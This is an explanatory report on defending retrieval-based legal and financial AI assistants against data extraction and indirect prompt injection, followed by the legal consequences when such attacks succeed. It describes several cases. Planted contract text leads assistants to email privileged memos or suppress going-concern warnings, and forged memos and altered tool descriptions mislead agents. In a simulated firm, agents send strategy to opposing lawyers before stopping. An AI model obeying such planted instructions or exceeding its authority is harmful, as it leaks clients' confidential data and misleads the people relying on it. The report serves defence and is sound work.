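The best protection against an extraction attack is a search that gives the model only documents the user is allowed to read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to build one. The system can store access labels with each passage and search only the permitted ones, keep a separate index for each client or matter, or search everything and remove the forbidden passages before they reach the model.

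Dropping passages after the search is the easiest defence to build, but the comparison rates it insufficient on its own for regulated data. If the filter fails, nothing else stops a forbidden passage from reaching the model. Filtering this late can also hide a warning from someone who is allowed to read it. Suppose the paralegal asks about a customer's right to leave a supply contract, and the top five results are three forbidden memos and two contract passages. The filter removes the memos, so the model gets only the two contract passages. It doesn't get the termination clause, which the paralegal may read, because that clause ranked sixth. If the filter runs before the ranking, the model gets five permitted passages, including the termination clause.

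Labels take a lot of work to maintain when access rules change, because each change can mean relabelling every passage it affects. Separate indexes give the strongest separation, but each group of teams that shares documents may need its own index. With n teams there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, so ten teams could in theory need 1,023 indexes, though no firm would need all of them. A sensible compromise is to use labels for most files and separate indexes for the most sensitive ones, such as the memos on a live acquisition.

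Fixed rules have worked better than using a language model to decide who can see what. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences, reports a test in which having the database enforce permissions cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to decide what each role should see, and its decisions were correct 85% of the time on synthetic data. According to the survey, a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken blocks, compared with 0.89 for *ARBITER*. Filters that try to recognise confidential subjects depend on how users phrase their questions, and they caught only 74% of cases when the question left out the project's name.

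Some designers build the permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform the vectors differently for each access policy, so that a question asked under one policy doesn't match documents stored under another. This lets several policies share one index without relying so heavily on labels. But similarity is a matter of degree, so a law firm would find this separation harder to verify than a yes-or-no access rule.

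*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which discusses agents that query company databases, argues that software outside the model should check permissions before a query runs and before the agent offers the user a choice of names. Otherwise, if the paralegal asks about "Harlow", the assistant could reply "Do you mean the Harlow lawsuit or the Harlow takeover?" and reveal the takeover without opening any documents.

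Searches that follow links need a check at every step. A system might start from a supply contract that the paralegal may read, follow a link to the customer's record, and continue to a memo about the customer. Checking only the contract would let the memo through. Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot that repeats the check at each link. Wrong labels can still defeat this kind of protection. The survey of defences reports that some systems combining link-following with ordinary search remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. In a store with 200 privileged memos, a 5% error rate would mislabel about ten.

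A firm can test its own filter fairly cheaply. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each, and sends 300 questions from users in one department about another's documents. A question counts as a leak if it brings back at least one forbidden passage. If a firm saw no leaks in 300 such questions, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the test is better at finding a broken filter than at proving that a filter works.

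Permissions on single documents also don't stop a user from combining them. The paralegal might have access to travel bookings, a calendar and an invoice from a takeover specialist, and the assistant could combine them in one answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore recommends a second check on the people and companies mentioned in the passages, just before the text reaches the model. That would catch some combinations but not all, because nobody can write a rule for every inference.

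None of this stops a planted instruction, because the assistant that reads it is working for a lawyer who is allowed to open the memos. Separate indexes would help only if the firm divided its files by author as well as by matter, and never let one session open both the seller's uploads and the privileged memos. The assistant could then no longer compare a contract with the firm's advice about it, which is one of its more useful functions.

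### Checking files as they arrive

Few researchers work on keeping bad documents out of the store. Xu and colleagues examined 56 defence papers, and only four focus mainly on protecting the store. The other 52 deal mostly with retrieval, generation and access, although most of the attack papers they examined describe attacks that start by poisoning the store.

Hidden text is the easiest thing to look for, because the text a person sees on a page should match the text software extracts from it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) uses this idea to build a detector, which first searches the extracted text for phrases that resemble instructions to an AI. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page, runs character recognition on the image, and compares the result with the extracted text. Suspicious words that are in the file but not in the image must be invisible to a reader. The method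 doesn't depend on how someone hid the text, so it works on white type, tiny type, text behind pictures and text off the edge of the page.

Murray tested the tool on all 3,257 available papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and it raised three false alarms. It also found the hidden instructions in all 113 documents that Murray knew contained them, mostly CVs and academic papers. That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for stock phrases similar to the ones the tool looks for.

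The false-alarm rate is the more impressive result. With the prompt-injection guard in the earlier calculation, only about 7% of alarms pointed to a real attack. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 contracts contain hidden instructions, that PhantomLint finds them all, and that its false-alarm rate on contracts is the same as on academic papers. It would raise about one false alarm among the 990 clean contracts, and the share of real attacks among its alarms would be

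10 / (10 + 990 × 0.00092) ≈ 0.92

Nobody has tested this defence on contracts or company filings, which may contain more stamps, signatures and poor scans that confuse character recognition. It took 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, 200 contracts would take just under four hours. That delay hardly matters in an acquisition that lasts weeks, but it would be too slow for a news feed.

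PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design. It would also miss hidden false data, such as an invented figure, unless the wording resembled an instruction. And because it looks for text that the extractor reads but a person can't see, it would miss a visible footer warning that the extractor dropped. The same comparison could run in both directions and report any large difference, regardless of wording. That would require character recognition on every page, and recognition errors would probably cause many more false alarms.

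The other check at this stage is to record each document's provenance, meaning who uploaded it, when, and whether anyone changed it afterwards. In the simulated law firm, an agent trusted a forged memo partly because it sat in the same vault as the real ones. With provenance records, the agent could have seen that no partner's account had uploaded the memo, and software could have barred the agent from acting on documents of unknown origin. Xu and colleagues list one method that ties an answer cryptographically to its sources, and two that trace a bad answer back to the passages responsible. Tracing would help the investment firm that finds out a year later that its agent missed a warning, if it still has the records.

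Checking a document's provenance doesn't establish whether it is true. The seller's false contract does come from the seller, and the false report of explosions at the White House in 2013 did come from the Associated Press's account.

### Comparing passages and removing suspicious ones

A retrieval system can also compare passages with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage. A second, smaller model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then picks the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked passages if two groups are the same size. The first model writes its final answer from that group.

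It is easy to see why this works when most passages are honest. Suppose k passages include m planted ones, the genuine passages all agree, and each planted passage contradicts every genuine one. A group without contradictions must then be entirely genuine or entirely planted. There are k − m genuine passages, so the genuine group is larger whenever

m < k / 2

Real contradiction checks make mistakes, and with some allowance for errors, the paper's proof covers attacks on up to a fifth of the passages.

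In tests on questions about recent news, the defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack. GPT-4o-mini, given ten passages, answered 77% of questions correctly without the defence and 76% with it. When the researchers planted an instruction in the top-ranked passage, accuracy fell to 49% without the defence and 70% with it. When the instruction was in the tenth passage, the figures were 64% and 76%. With a small Mistral model, the defence raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, mostly because the model had to answer from each passage separately.

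The method gives more weight to passages that the search ranks highly. In a version for longer lists, which samples from 50 passages, a planted document ranked first got into the final group 61% of the time, or 72% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. A planted document ranked last got in less than 1% of the time. Favouring high ranks is reasonable for a web search, where reaching the top is hard, but makes less sense for a folder of the seller's contracts, where a high rank shows only that a passage resembles the question. Shen and colleagues suggest using other signs of reliability inside companies, such as the seniority of a document's author.

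This defence can remove genuine warnings even when there is no attack. Suppose the portfolio manager asks whether there is any doubt that the company will survive, and the search returns the going-concern warning along with four passages about new customers, lower costs, a cash forecast and talks with the bank. If the model takes each of the four favourable passages to mean "no doubt", the warning contradicts them all. Those four then form the largest consistent group, and the defence removes the warning. Shen and colleagues first drop passages from which the model can't answer the question, so the warning would survive if the model recognised that the favourable passages don't settle the matter. A majority vote suits facts that many independent sources report, such as the name of a chief executive, but a company may state its going-concern doubt in only a few places.

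TrustRAG, another defence, removes passages more aggressively. It looks for groups of passages whose vectors are unusually close together, because an attacker's documents often resemble each other. It also removes documents that conflict with what the model already knows. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG with no attack under way, using a small Llama model and two collections of general questions, HotpotQA and NeoQA. Models often know the answers to HotpotQA already, because it is old and draws on Wikipedia, but they have to rely on the documents for NeoQA, which is about invented events.

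| Collection | System | Retrieved documents removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | Ordinary retrieval | 0% | 29.1% |
| NeoQA | With TrustRAG | 91.5% | 5.8% |
| NeoQA | No documents at all | 100% | 3.3% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary retrieval | 0% | 49.1% |
| HotpotQA | With TrustRAG | 12.8% | 43.7% |
| HotpotQA | No documents at all | 100% | 37.2% |

The documents raised accuracy on NeoQA by 25.8 percentage points, but only about a tenth of that gain (2.5 points) remained with TrustRAG. The loss on HotpotQA was smaller, but TrustRAG still removed nearly half of the gain (5.4 of 11.9 points). Jung and colleagues tried a range of settings for TrustRAG, and accuracy on NeoQA stayed between 4% and 13% throughout.

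A company's filings resemble NeoQA more than HotpotQA. The model can't have learned last month's going-concern warning in training, and anything it did learn about the company may suggest that the company was healthy. A defence that removes whatever conflicts with the model's knowledge would then remove the warning as an error. Annual reports also repeat themselves, so genuine passages about debt may be similar enough for TrustRAG to flag them as suspicious. Jung and colleagues didn't test filings, so a firm should test any such filter on its own documents, without an attack, before using it.

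Jung and colleagues planted ten documents for each HotpotQA question, mixing true text with false so that the documents looked less alike. Across seven defences, the attack made GPT-5.4-mini give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 62% of the time on average. TrustRAG reduced this to 24%, compared with 57% for a reranker and 70% when a language model screened the documents. A simple check for passages containing the user's question stopped most older attacks but hardly affected this one. The attacker had to know the question and place ten documents in the store, which a seller can easily do but an outside emailer usually can't.

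Marking suspicious passages seems safer than deleting them. The model could still read the warning, and the manager could learn from the answer that one source contradicted the others. A system that deletes passages should at least show how many it removed, because a manager who learned that 46 of 50 had been deleted would probably open the report.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Planted text can't leak a memo if the assistant has no way to send it. A research assistant that only answers questions on screen doesn't need email, and its answers don't need to load images from outside websites. Users lose little when such features are removed if nobody uses them. How the restrictions are implemented matters, because the EchoLeak attack got through even though Copilot already had a list of approved image sites.

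An assistant that writes to clients needs email, so the firm has to limit whom it can write to. A list of approved addresses for each acquisition would block emails to a stranger but not to the seller's lawyers, who are on the list because the firm writes to them every day. The rule therefore has to depend on the document as well as the address. It could let the memos go only to the client and to colleagues working on the deal, while draft contracts could also go to the other side. In the simulated law firm, such a rule would have blocked emails that sent the strategy to the opposing lawyer. It might not have stopped an agent from putting privileged information into a court filing, since the court is a proper recipient.

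These rules also have to apply when the assistant reuses a document's contents elsewhere. If it summarises a memo in a new email, the email has no label unless the software copies the memo's label to it. The simplest approach is to treat everything the assistant writes after opening a memo as privileged. That is safe but annoying, because an email about a meeting time would need special permission if the lawyer had asked about the memo earlier in the session.

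Human approval covers cases that nobody wrote a rule for. The software holds each email until a lawyer has seen the recipients, text and attachments. It must do this before the agent acts, because some agents in the simulated law firm sent the email first and stopped afterwards. If an assistant prepares 40 emails a day and each takes 15 seconds to check, the lawyer spends only ten minutes a day on them. But if one email in 5,000 is hostile, the lawyer will see one about every 125 working days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. If the software requires approval only for new outside recipients and privileged material, there may be three requests a day, and each will seem worth reading.

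A plausible story can also deceive the person who approves requests. The forged memo in the simulated firm cited a court order, and a busy partner might have accepted it as readily as the agent did. The approval screen would need to show the request's source, so the partner could see that the order appeared only in an uploaded memo and not in the court's records.

A more thorough defence keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the documents but has no tools, and returns only the information the program requests. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks the firm's rules before every action.

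Suppose the lawyer asks the assistant to summarise the seller's newest contracts and email the summary to a colleague called Anna. The planning model writes a program that fetches the contracts, gets a summary from the reading model and sends it to Anna. One of the contracts contains an instruction to send the memos on price to an outside address. The reading model may well try to follow it, but it can't open the memos or send anything. The program has no step that opens or sends the memos either, so at worst Anna gets a bad summary.

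The design can't prevent that bad summary. The reading model decides what the contract says, so planted text can still make it leave out a termination clause. The planner also has to trust its tool descriptions, so the altered descriptions that worked so well in the simulated law firm could still mislead it. Some legal work can't be planned in advance. If the lawyer says "do whatever the court's order requires", the next step depends on the order, so the system has to either let the document influence the plan or ask the lawyer. A firm would also have to write and update the rules on who may receive what.

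Leaks through the agent's own web searches are harder to control, because no lawyer will approve every search. A rule could bar searches that include names and figures from the memos, but it would also prevent much of the research the lawyer wanted. For the most sensitive deals, it may be better to download the public material in bulk and search it inside the firm.

### A list of required findings

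Limits on an agent's actions do not protect the portfolio manager whose one-page note omits the going-concern warning. The harm comes from the note itself, which the agent can write without special permissions.

One remedy is to replace the free-form summary with a checklist. The firm lists the subjects every note must cover, such as doubt about the company's survival, breached loan terms, lawsuits, dependence on one customer and a change of auditor. For each subject, the agent must either quote a passage and say where it is, or write "not found", so that readers can see what is missing.

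The list also makes the warning harder to crowd out of the search results, because it replaces a general question about the company's finances with a direct one about its survival. For a single annual report, the firm could skip the search and give the model the entire text. A 200-page report might come to 130,000 tokens, which costs more to process than five passages, but the model would receive the warning however low a search would have ranked it.

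Ordinary software can catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the file, but it can't check that a quotation answers the question. Planted text might lead the agent to quote a real but harmless sentence about the company's cash, and that quotation would pass the check. When the agent reports "not found", a keyword search of the whole file for a phrase like "substantial doubt" can serve as a second check. The search takes little computing and doesn't use a model that the planted text could influence.

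The method misses problems that aren't on the list, and a company's most serious problem may be an unusual one, such as a factory on land it doesn't own. Adding an open question at the end ("what else could harm investors?") helps somewhat, but it brings back the weaknesses of a free summary. The list also can't recover a footer that the extraction program dropped. A false claim that the auditors have withdrawn their doubt can still produce a wrong answer with a genuine citation.

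Checking "not found" by hand takes time. Suppose a law firm's 30 questions over 200 contracts produce 5,000 answers of "not found", and 5% of them are wrong because the model is careless. A lawyer who opens 60 at random will find at least one mistake with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the model is otherwise perfect and an attacker has changed one answer, the same 60 checks will find it only 1.2% of the time. Random checks measure how reliable the agent is, but they rarely catch a seller who has altered one important contract. The lawyer should instead read the contracts that matter most to the price, regardless of the agent's answers.

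### Better detectors or tighter limits?

The argument for better detectors is that they let the agent keep its abilities. A law firm buys an assistant to read the other side's contracts, consult the firm's advice and write to people, and strict limits remove much of that value. Detectors also alert the firm to attacks. In Parauapebas, the alert led to a fine, whereas an assistant that merely couldn't act on the hidden text would not have alerted the judge. Detectors are also improving, as general-purpose language models caught far more of the instructions aimed at contract reviewers than the specialised guards did.

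Tighter limits don't depend on anyone recognising the attack. A mail rule blocks a memo whether the instruction to send it was in white text, in a forged court order or in a phrase that no detector has seen before. Attackers can change their wording to evade detectors, yet Xu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know how those defences work. They also point out that many defences look for odd text, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits in with the surrounding documents.

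Limits on an agent's actions seem to be a better defence against leaks than detectors. One leaked memo can decide a negotiation, and a seller can prepare several versions of an attack, so a detector that misses one attack in ten leaves a serious risk. Detectors are still worth having as an alarm. For suppressed warnings, limits on actions don't help, and detectors can't identify a false statement from its wording. The best protection against suppressed warnings is a list of required findings, along with someone who reads the important documents.

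| Defence | User who extracts documents | Leak caused by planted text | Suppressed warning | False evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission filter before the search | Stops it if the labels are right | Limits what can leak | No help | No help | Keeping labels correct |
| Comparing visible and extracted text | No help | Finds hidden instructions | Finds hidden instructions | Little help | About a minute per document |
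| Provenance records | No help | Helps if the agent ignores unknown sources | Helps trace the cause | Shows the source, not the truth | Record-keeping |
| Language model that screens documents | No help | Catches many instructions | Catches some planted text | Weak | Model calls, some false alarms |
| ReliabilityRAG | No help | Helps if most passages are honest | Can remove a lone warning | Helps if most passages are honest | About 0.4 seconds per question |
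| TrustRAG | No help | Some help | Can remove genuine warnings | Some help | Most of the evidence, in the NeoQA test |
| Limits on outgoing data | No help | Stops the routes they cover | No help | No help | Blocked or delayed messages |
| Human approval | No help | Catches what the reviewer notices | No help | Can stop a bad trade or payment | Staff time and attention |
| Separate planning and reading models | No help | Stops documents from adding actions | No help | No help | Less flexible tasks, rules to maintain |
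| List of required findings | No help | No help | Exposes gaps on listed subjects | Little help | Extra model calls and reading |

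## What do the rules of law and finance require when an attack succeeds?

When an attack succeeds, the firm's legal position depends mostly on how careful it was beforehand and how quickly it acted afterwards. A lawyer or investment adviser can't escape responsibility by showing that software made the mistake. No court appears to have ruled on a leak or missed warning caused by a planted document, so the closest decisions concern careless people and untested software.

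### The lawyer's duty of confidentiality

Suppose the seller's planted contract has caused the law firm's assistant to email the memo on the buyer's highest price to an outside address. Under Rule 1.6(c) of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules, lawyers must make "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised disclosure of client information. The Model Rules are a template, and lawyers are bound by the version their state adopts.

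A leak doesn't break the rule if the lawyer made reasonable efforts to prevent it, according to the official comment, which the State Bar of Wisconsin reproduces in Idaho's version. The ABA's comment lists factors for judging those efforts, including how sensitive the information is, how likely a leak would be without more safeguards, and what those safeguards would cost. The most a client will pay is very sensitive information, and having a lawyer approve the assistant's outgoing emails costs little. A firm that skipped this step would have difficulty showing that its efforts were reasonable, however clever the attack.

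LLRX's *Prompt Injection: What Lawyers Considering Agentic AI Must Know* makes the duty sound stricter than it is. Its claim that the duty "focuses on the result, not the mechanism" is hard to square with the comment. The article more convincingly suggests that a disciplinary body would probably look at whether the lawyer assessed the risk, limited the agent's authority, monitored the agent and responded properly to the leak. It also makes the reasonable prediction that courts will treat agents like the non-lawyer staff whom lawyers already have to supervise.

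The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, says that before lawyers put client information into a tool, they should consider who else could see it, inside the firm as well as outside. It mostly covers information that lawyers enter themselves, not attacks in which a stranger's document makes the tool send information out. Guidance from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates that state's lawyers, deals with retrieval directly. It warns that a separate company may run the retrieval database and keep confidential text there word for word, so lawyers should find out which subcontractors are involved.

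The firm also has to tell its client. An earlier ABA opinion, number 483, advises lawyers to notify current clients when a breach has probably exposed important confidential information. This is urgent in an acquisition, because the buyer needs to know before making its next offer.

### Is the memo still privileged?

Privilege can't make the seller forget the price. It matters if the two companies later end up in court and the seller wants to use the memo as evidence. (A court might also decide that the passages on price were business advice, which was never privileged.)

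Rule 502(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is the best-known test for whether an accidental disclosure gives up, or "waives", privilege. But it only covers disclosures made in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency, so it doesn't cover one made in a private acquisition. A court would normally have to apply other law there, usually a state's. According to the US law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, courts are split. Most find a waiver only if the party was careless and failed to ask for the document back in time. A few find a waiver only if it was intentional, and others treat any accidental disclosure as a waiver. Under the majority view, confidential communications that someone intercepts "despite reasonable precautions remain privileged".

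Judges can disagree about what is reasonable even on the same facts. *Failing To Prevent Inadvertent Disclosures Can Be Costly* (Grosdidier, 2017) describes *Harleysville*, a 2017 case in which an insurer put privileged files in an online account without a password. The opposing lawyers came across the link and downloaded the files. A magistrate judge found that the insurer had waived privilege, but the district judge reversed that finding. According to the blog Ride the Lightning, the district judge also criticised the opposing lawyers for hiding that they had the files. A seller's lawyer who received the buyer's memo from an AI assistant would therefore be unwise to read it and keep quiet about having it.

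Now suppose the buyer and seller are suing each other in federal court. While sending documents to the other side, the assistant follows a planted instruction and includes a strategy memo. Rule 502(b) now applies, so privilege survives if the disclosure was inadvertent, the holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the holder promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. In *U.S. Home Corporation v. Settlers Crossing*, the judge required the party claiming privilege to prove all three.

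Inadvertence should usually be the easiest to prove. K&L Gates' *Prowess, Inc. v. Raysearch Labs. AB* summarises a 2013 case in which a party sent an entire folder instead of selected documents from it, and the court accepted this as inadvertent. A disclosure made by an assistant following a planted command looks much like that mistake. The outcome is less clear if a forged court order deceived a lawyer into approving the email, because the lawyer did mean to send the memo.

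The argument would probably centre on the precautions taken. K&L Gates' *Expert's Inadvertent Production Results in Waiver of Privilege* (2012) describes a lawyer in California who had someone else collect documents from his New York office. Privileged material went to the other side, and the court pointed out that the lawyer could have had the documents sent to him first. The same reasoning supports having a person approve an AI assistant's emails before they are sent.

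Failing to test a tool can also lead to a loss of privilege. ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Disclosure Goof Waived Attorney-Client Privilege, Judge Rules* reports a 2008 decision, shortly before Rule 502 took effect, in which a company lost privilege in 165 documents after relying on an untested keyword search. A firm that had never tested its own assistant with planted text would be in a similar position. The other side could also quote the suppliers' statements reproduced in LLRX's article, which include Anthropic's warning against using one of its browser tools for sensitive information and OpenAI's statement that prompt injection "remains an open challenge".

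Courts also look at how much leaked and how thorough the review was, according to Foley & Lardner. In *Prowess*, only 16 of 60,000 documents (less than 0.03%) got past trained and supervised reviewers. K&L Gates' *Despite Alleged Inadvertence of Production, Court Finds Privilege Waived* (2009) describes a case in which the court considered 260 privileged documents significant and had no evidence of any precautions. Such counts are less informative after an attack, because the attacker chose the document. One leaked memo out of 60,000 files could look like careful work even if the firm had no safeguards.

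On the last condition, the 2009 court said the "crucial question" was when the party realised its mistake. In *Prowess*, the party contacted the other side the next day, while in the 2012 case more than two months went by. An attack like EchoLeak leaves no sign for the user, so a firm might reasonably not notice for months. Under the official note to Rule 502, parties don't have to recheck everything they have sent, but they must follow up obvious signs of a mistake. An unread alert from a prompt-injection guard could well be such a sign.

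| Condition | Facts that would help the firm | Facts that would hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent | The assistant sent the memo without anyone's approval | A lawyer saw the memo attached and approved the email |
| Reasonable steps to prevent it | Permission filters, tests with planted text, approval for new recipients | Full access for the assistant, no tests, ignored warnings from the supplier |
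| Prompt correction | Logs that show what left and when, a demand for return the same day | Missing logs, unread alerts, weeks of internal discussion |

Letting the assistant send memos without approval makes the leak look more accidental, but it also makes the precautions look worse.

Everlaw's *Federal Rule of Evidence 502* explains that to correct the mistake, the firm has to notify the recipient, claim privilege and ask for the memo's return. The recipient must then return, set aside or destroy the memo, and can't use it until the court rules on the claim. This procedure works when the recipient is an opposing party, but not when it is an unknown outsider with a throwaway email address.

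Rule 502(d) offers better protection, because it lets a federal judge order that disclosures connected with the case don't waive privilege. With a suitable order, the firm may not have to prove that it was careful. A firm that uses agents in federal litigation has good reason to ask for one early. A firm working on an acquisition can't get such an order, because no judge is involved.

Sheehan and Solwa (2026) warn in *Prompt injection: Are legal-tech investigations safe during the AI boom?* that an attack could waive privilege over a whole subject, not just the leaked document. This seems exaggerated for US federal proceedings, where Rule 502(a) extends a waiver to other documents only if the waiver was intentional and fairness requires it.

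Courts disagree about whether giving information to an AI provider waives privilege. In *Heppner*, a 2026 case in New York, Judge Rakoff wrote that a client had waived any privilege in information he typed into Claude, just as if he had told any other third party. King & Spalding notes that the judge wrote this in a footnote, and that more secure AI tools might lead to a different result. Reed Smith's *Think Before You Prompt* describes a ruling that went the other way, in which the court asked whether everyone with a Gmail account gives up confidentiality because Google can access their emails. The users in these cases chose to share their information, unlike the victim of an attack. But the disagreement still matters to a firm that is attacked, because if it had already waived privilege by giving its files to an AI provider, there would be no privilege left for the leak to affect.

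### How England and Wales differ

English courts focus more on the recipient. Under rule 31.20 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that was mistakenly allowed to inspect a privileged document can use it only with the court's permission. In *Al Fayed* (2002), the Court of Appeal treated fraud, or a mistake that would have been obvious to a reasonable solicitor, as grounds for preventing the use of such a document. Someone who planted the instruction knows how the memo got out, so this test should favour the victim even if the victim's precautions were poor.

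In *Ashburton v Pape* (1913), a litigant improperly obtained copies of his opponent's letters from a solicitor's clerk, outside formal disclosure, and the Court of Appeal barred him from using them. No English court appears to have decided whether the same rule applies to documents obtained by tricking an AI assistant.

The code of conduct for solicitors requires them to keep clients' affairs confidential. It has no express exception for solicitors who made reasonable efforts to do so, though the regulator considers how serious a breach was. In *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, Smith (2026) advises solicitors never to rely on an AI summary of someone else's document without checking the document. This is a practitioner's advice, not a rule, but an English court might find it useful when deciding what a careful solicitor would have done.

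### Who is responsible for a missed warning?

Suppose the investment firm manages clients' money and kept the shares because the agent's note omitted the going-concern warning. The company then failed. A US investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which includes taking care over its advice, and it can't hand that duty to software. Mondaq's *AI Model Validation In Regulated Financial Firms* describes the regulators' position as "technology neutral", meaning the same requirements apply whether an employee, ordinary software or an AI system does the work.

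That doesn't make the firm liable for every loss. Liability would depend on whether the portfolio manager acted with reasonable care, and reading only a one-page note would be hard to defend when the annual report was public. Proof of an attack would help the firm if the attacker got past sensible checks, but much less if someone could have found the warning by searching the report for "substantial doubt".

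Brokers have more detailed rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, requires them under Rule 3110 to supervise their business. If a broker publishes research, Rule 2241 also requires procedures to ensure that its facts come from reliable information and that any recommendation fairly presents the risks. A published recommendation that left out the going-concern warning could therefore be a problem for the broker even if an agent wrote it. (The rule doesn't reach the investment firm's internal note.)

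According to National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons*, a brokerage firm must also investigate a problem's cause, its extent and any harm to customers, and may have to report the problem. The article is about employees who misuse AI, but an attack on an agent would call for much the same investigation.

### What have financial regulators said about agents?

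In the US, the SEC has no rule specifically for these agents. In 2023 it proposed a rule on "predictive data analytics" that was broad enough to cover some spreadsheets, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). SEC examiners instead check AI use against existing duties.

The SEC examiners' latest priorities came out on 23 October 2026 and, following an executive order, call AI "super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*, examiners will check, among other things, whether firms describe their AI accurately, whether its advice suits the investor, and how firms prepare for AI-written phishing messages and imitated voices. The article doesn't mention documents that mislead a firm's own agent, but the duties it describes are broad enough to cover them. Examination priorities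 aren't law, however. The previous year's edition, the SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026), opens with a notice that it contains staff views and has "no legal force or effect".

FINRA has been more specific about agents. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026) lists risks that include agents exceeding their authority, disclosing sensitive data and taking steps that nobody can trace afterwards. The article states that it creates no new requirements. According to Young's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026), FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that brokers test their AI tools and monitor their inputs and outputs. DLA Piper (2025) reads the report as expecting at least some human oversight or quality checks.

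The Financial Stability Board, an international body whose recommendations don't bind firms directly, published its final guidance in October 2026. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the board wants firms to define when an agent must ask for human approval and to oversee riskier uses more closely. The board also dropped its draft advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees", because agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is consistent with FINRA's position that the duties stay the same, because the same duty can require different checks for agents and people. For example, a junior analyst who had read a going-concern warning would be unlikely to leave it out because of a sentence addressed to AI reviewers.

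In guidance from October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), firms should also include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reports. If an agent nearly acted on a planted instruction, that might count as a near-miss, but the firm could report it only if it noticed.

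### Leaked customer data

The rules on customer data apply if a planted document makes the investment firm's agent send out clients' account records, but not if the agent only misses a warning. The SEC's Regulation S-P requires brokers, registered advisers and some other financial firms to have a written programme for detecting and responding to such leaks. Its 2024 amendments now apply to all covered firms. Larger firms had to comply by 3 December 2025 and smaller ones by 3 June 2026, according to WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026).

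Under the amended rule, the firm generally has to notify affected customers within 30 days of learning of a probable leak, unless it investigates and finds that serious harm is unlikely. A service provider has 72 hours to tell the firm about a leak. If the firm can't work out whose records leaked, it has to notify everyone whose sensitive information was in the affected system. For example, if an agent with access to 50,000 client files leaked 12 of them, a firm without good logs might have to send 50,000 letters instead of 12.

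The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes a financial firm's management ultimately responsible for technology risk. The firm remains fully responsible when it uses an outside supplier. Firms must report major incidents that compromise their systems' security and harm data or services. A large leak of client records through an agent would probably qualify. It is less clear that an agent's note would qualify if it omitted the going-concern warning in a company's annual report, because the report is intact and the system is still running.

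### What could happen to the attacker?

Courts can punish an attack on their own process even if it fails. The judges in Connecticut and Parauapebas did so, although the hidden text had changed nothing. No judge oversees a seller's private negotiations. A seller's lawyer who planted hidden text could face professional discipline for dishonesty, but Smith points out that a solicitor might pass on a client's document without knowing what is hidden in it.

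Computer-misuse law applies less clearly. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. The seller never logged in to the law firm's system. A prosecutor could argue that the seller gained access through the assistant, while the defence could reply that the firm had asked for the contract and chose to let its software act on it. Another part of the Act covers intentionally causing damage by sending a "program, information, code, or command". A planted instruction might be a command, but the Act defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a memo may not qualify.

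The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 seems easier to apply. It covers someone who makes a computer perform a function to get access to data they know they aren't allowed to see, even if they don't log in. Courts don't appear to have tested either statute on indirect prompt injection.

A buyer who signed because a warning was suppressed could sue for fraud. The usual claim requires a false statement of fact, made knowingly, on which the buyer relied. A false claim that both sides' lawyers had approved a clause fits that description well. An instruction to an AI agent to leave a clause out of a summary isn't true or false, but the buyer could argue concealment. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, treats an action meant to stop someone from learning a fact as equivalent to a claim that the fact doesn't exist. The seller would answer that the clause was in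 the contract and the buyer should have read it.

For the crime of fraud in England and Wales, it mostly doesn't matter that the seller deceived a machine. Under the Fraud Act 2006, someone can make a false representation to a system or device even if no other person is involved. A civil claim might still depend on showing that a person relied on the assistant's wrong answer.

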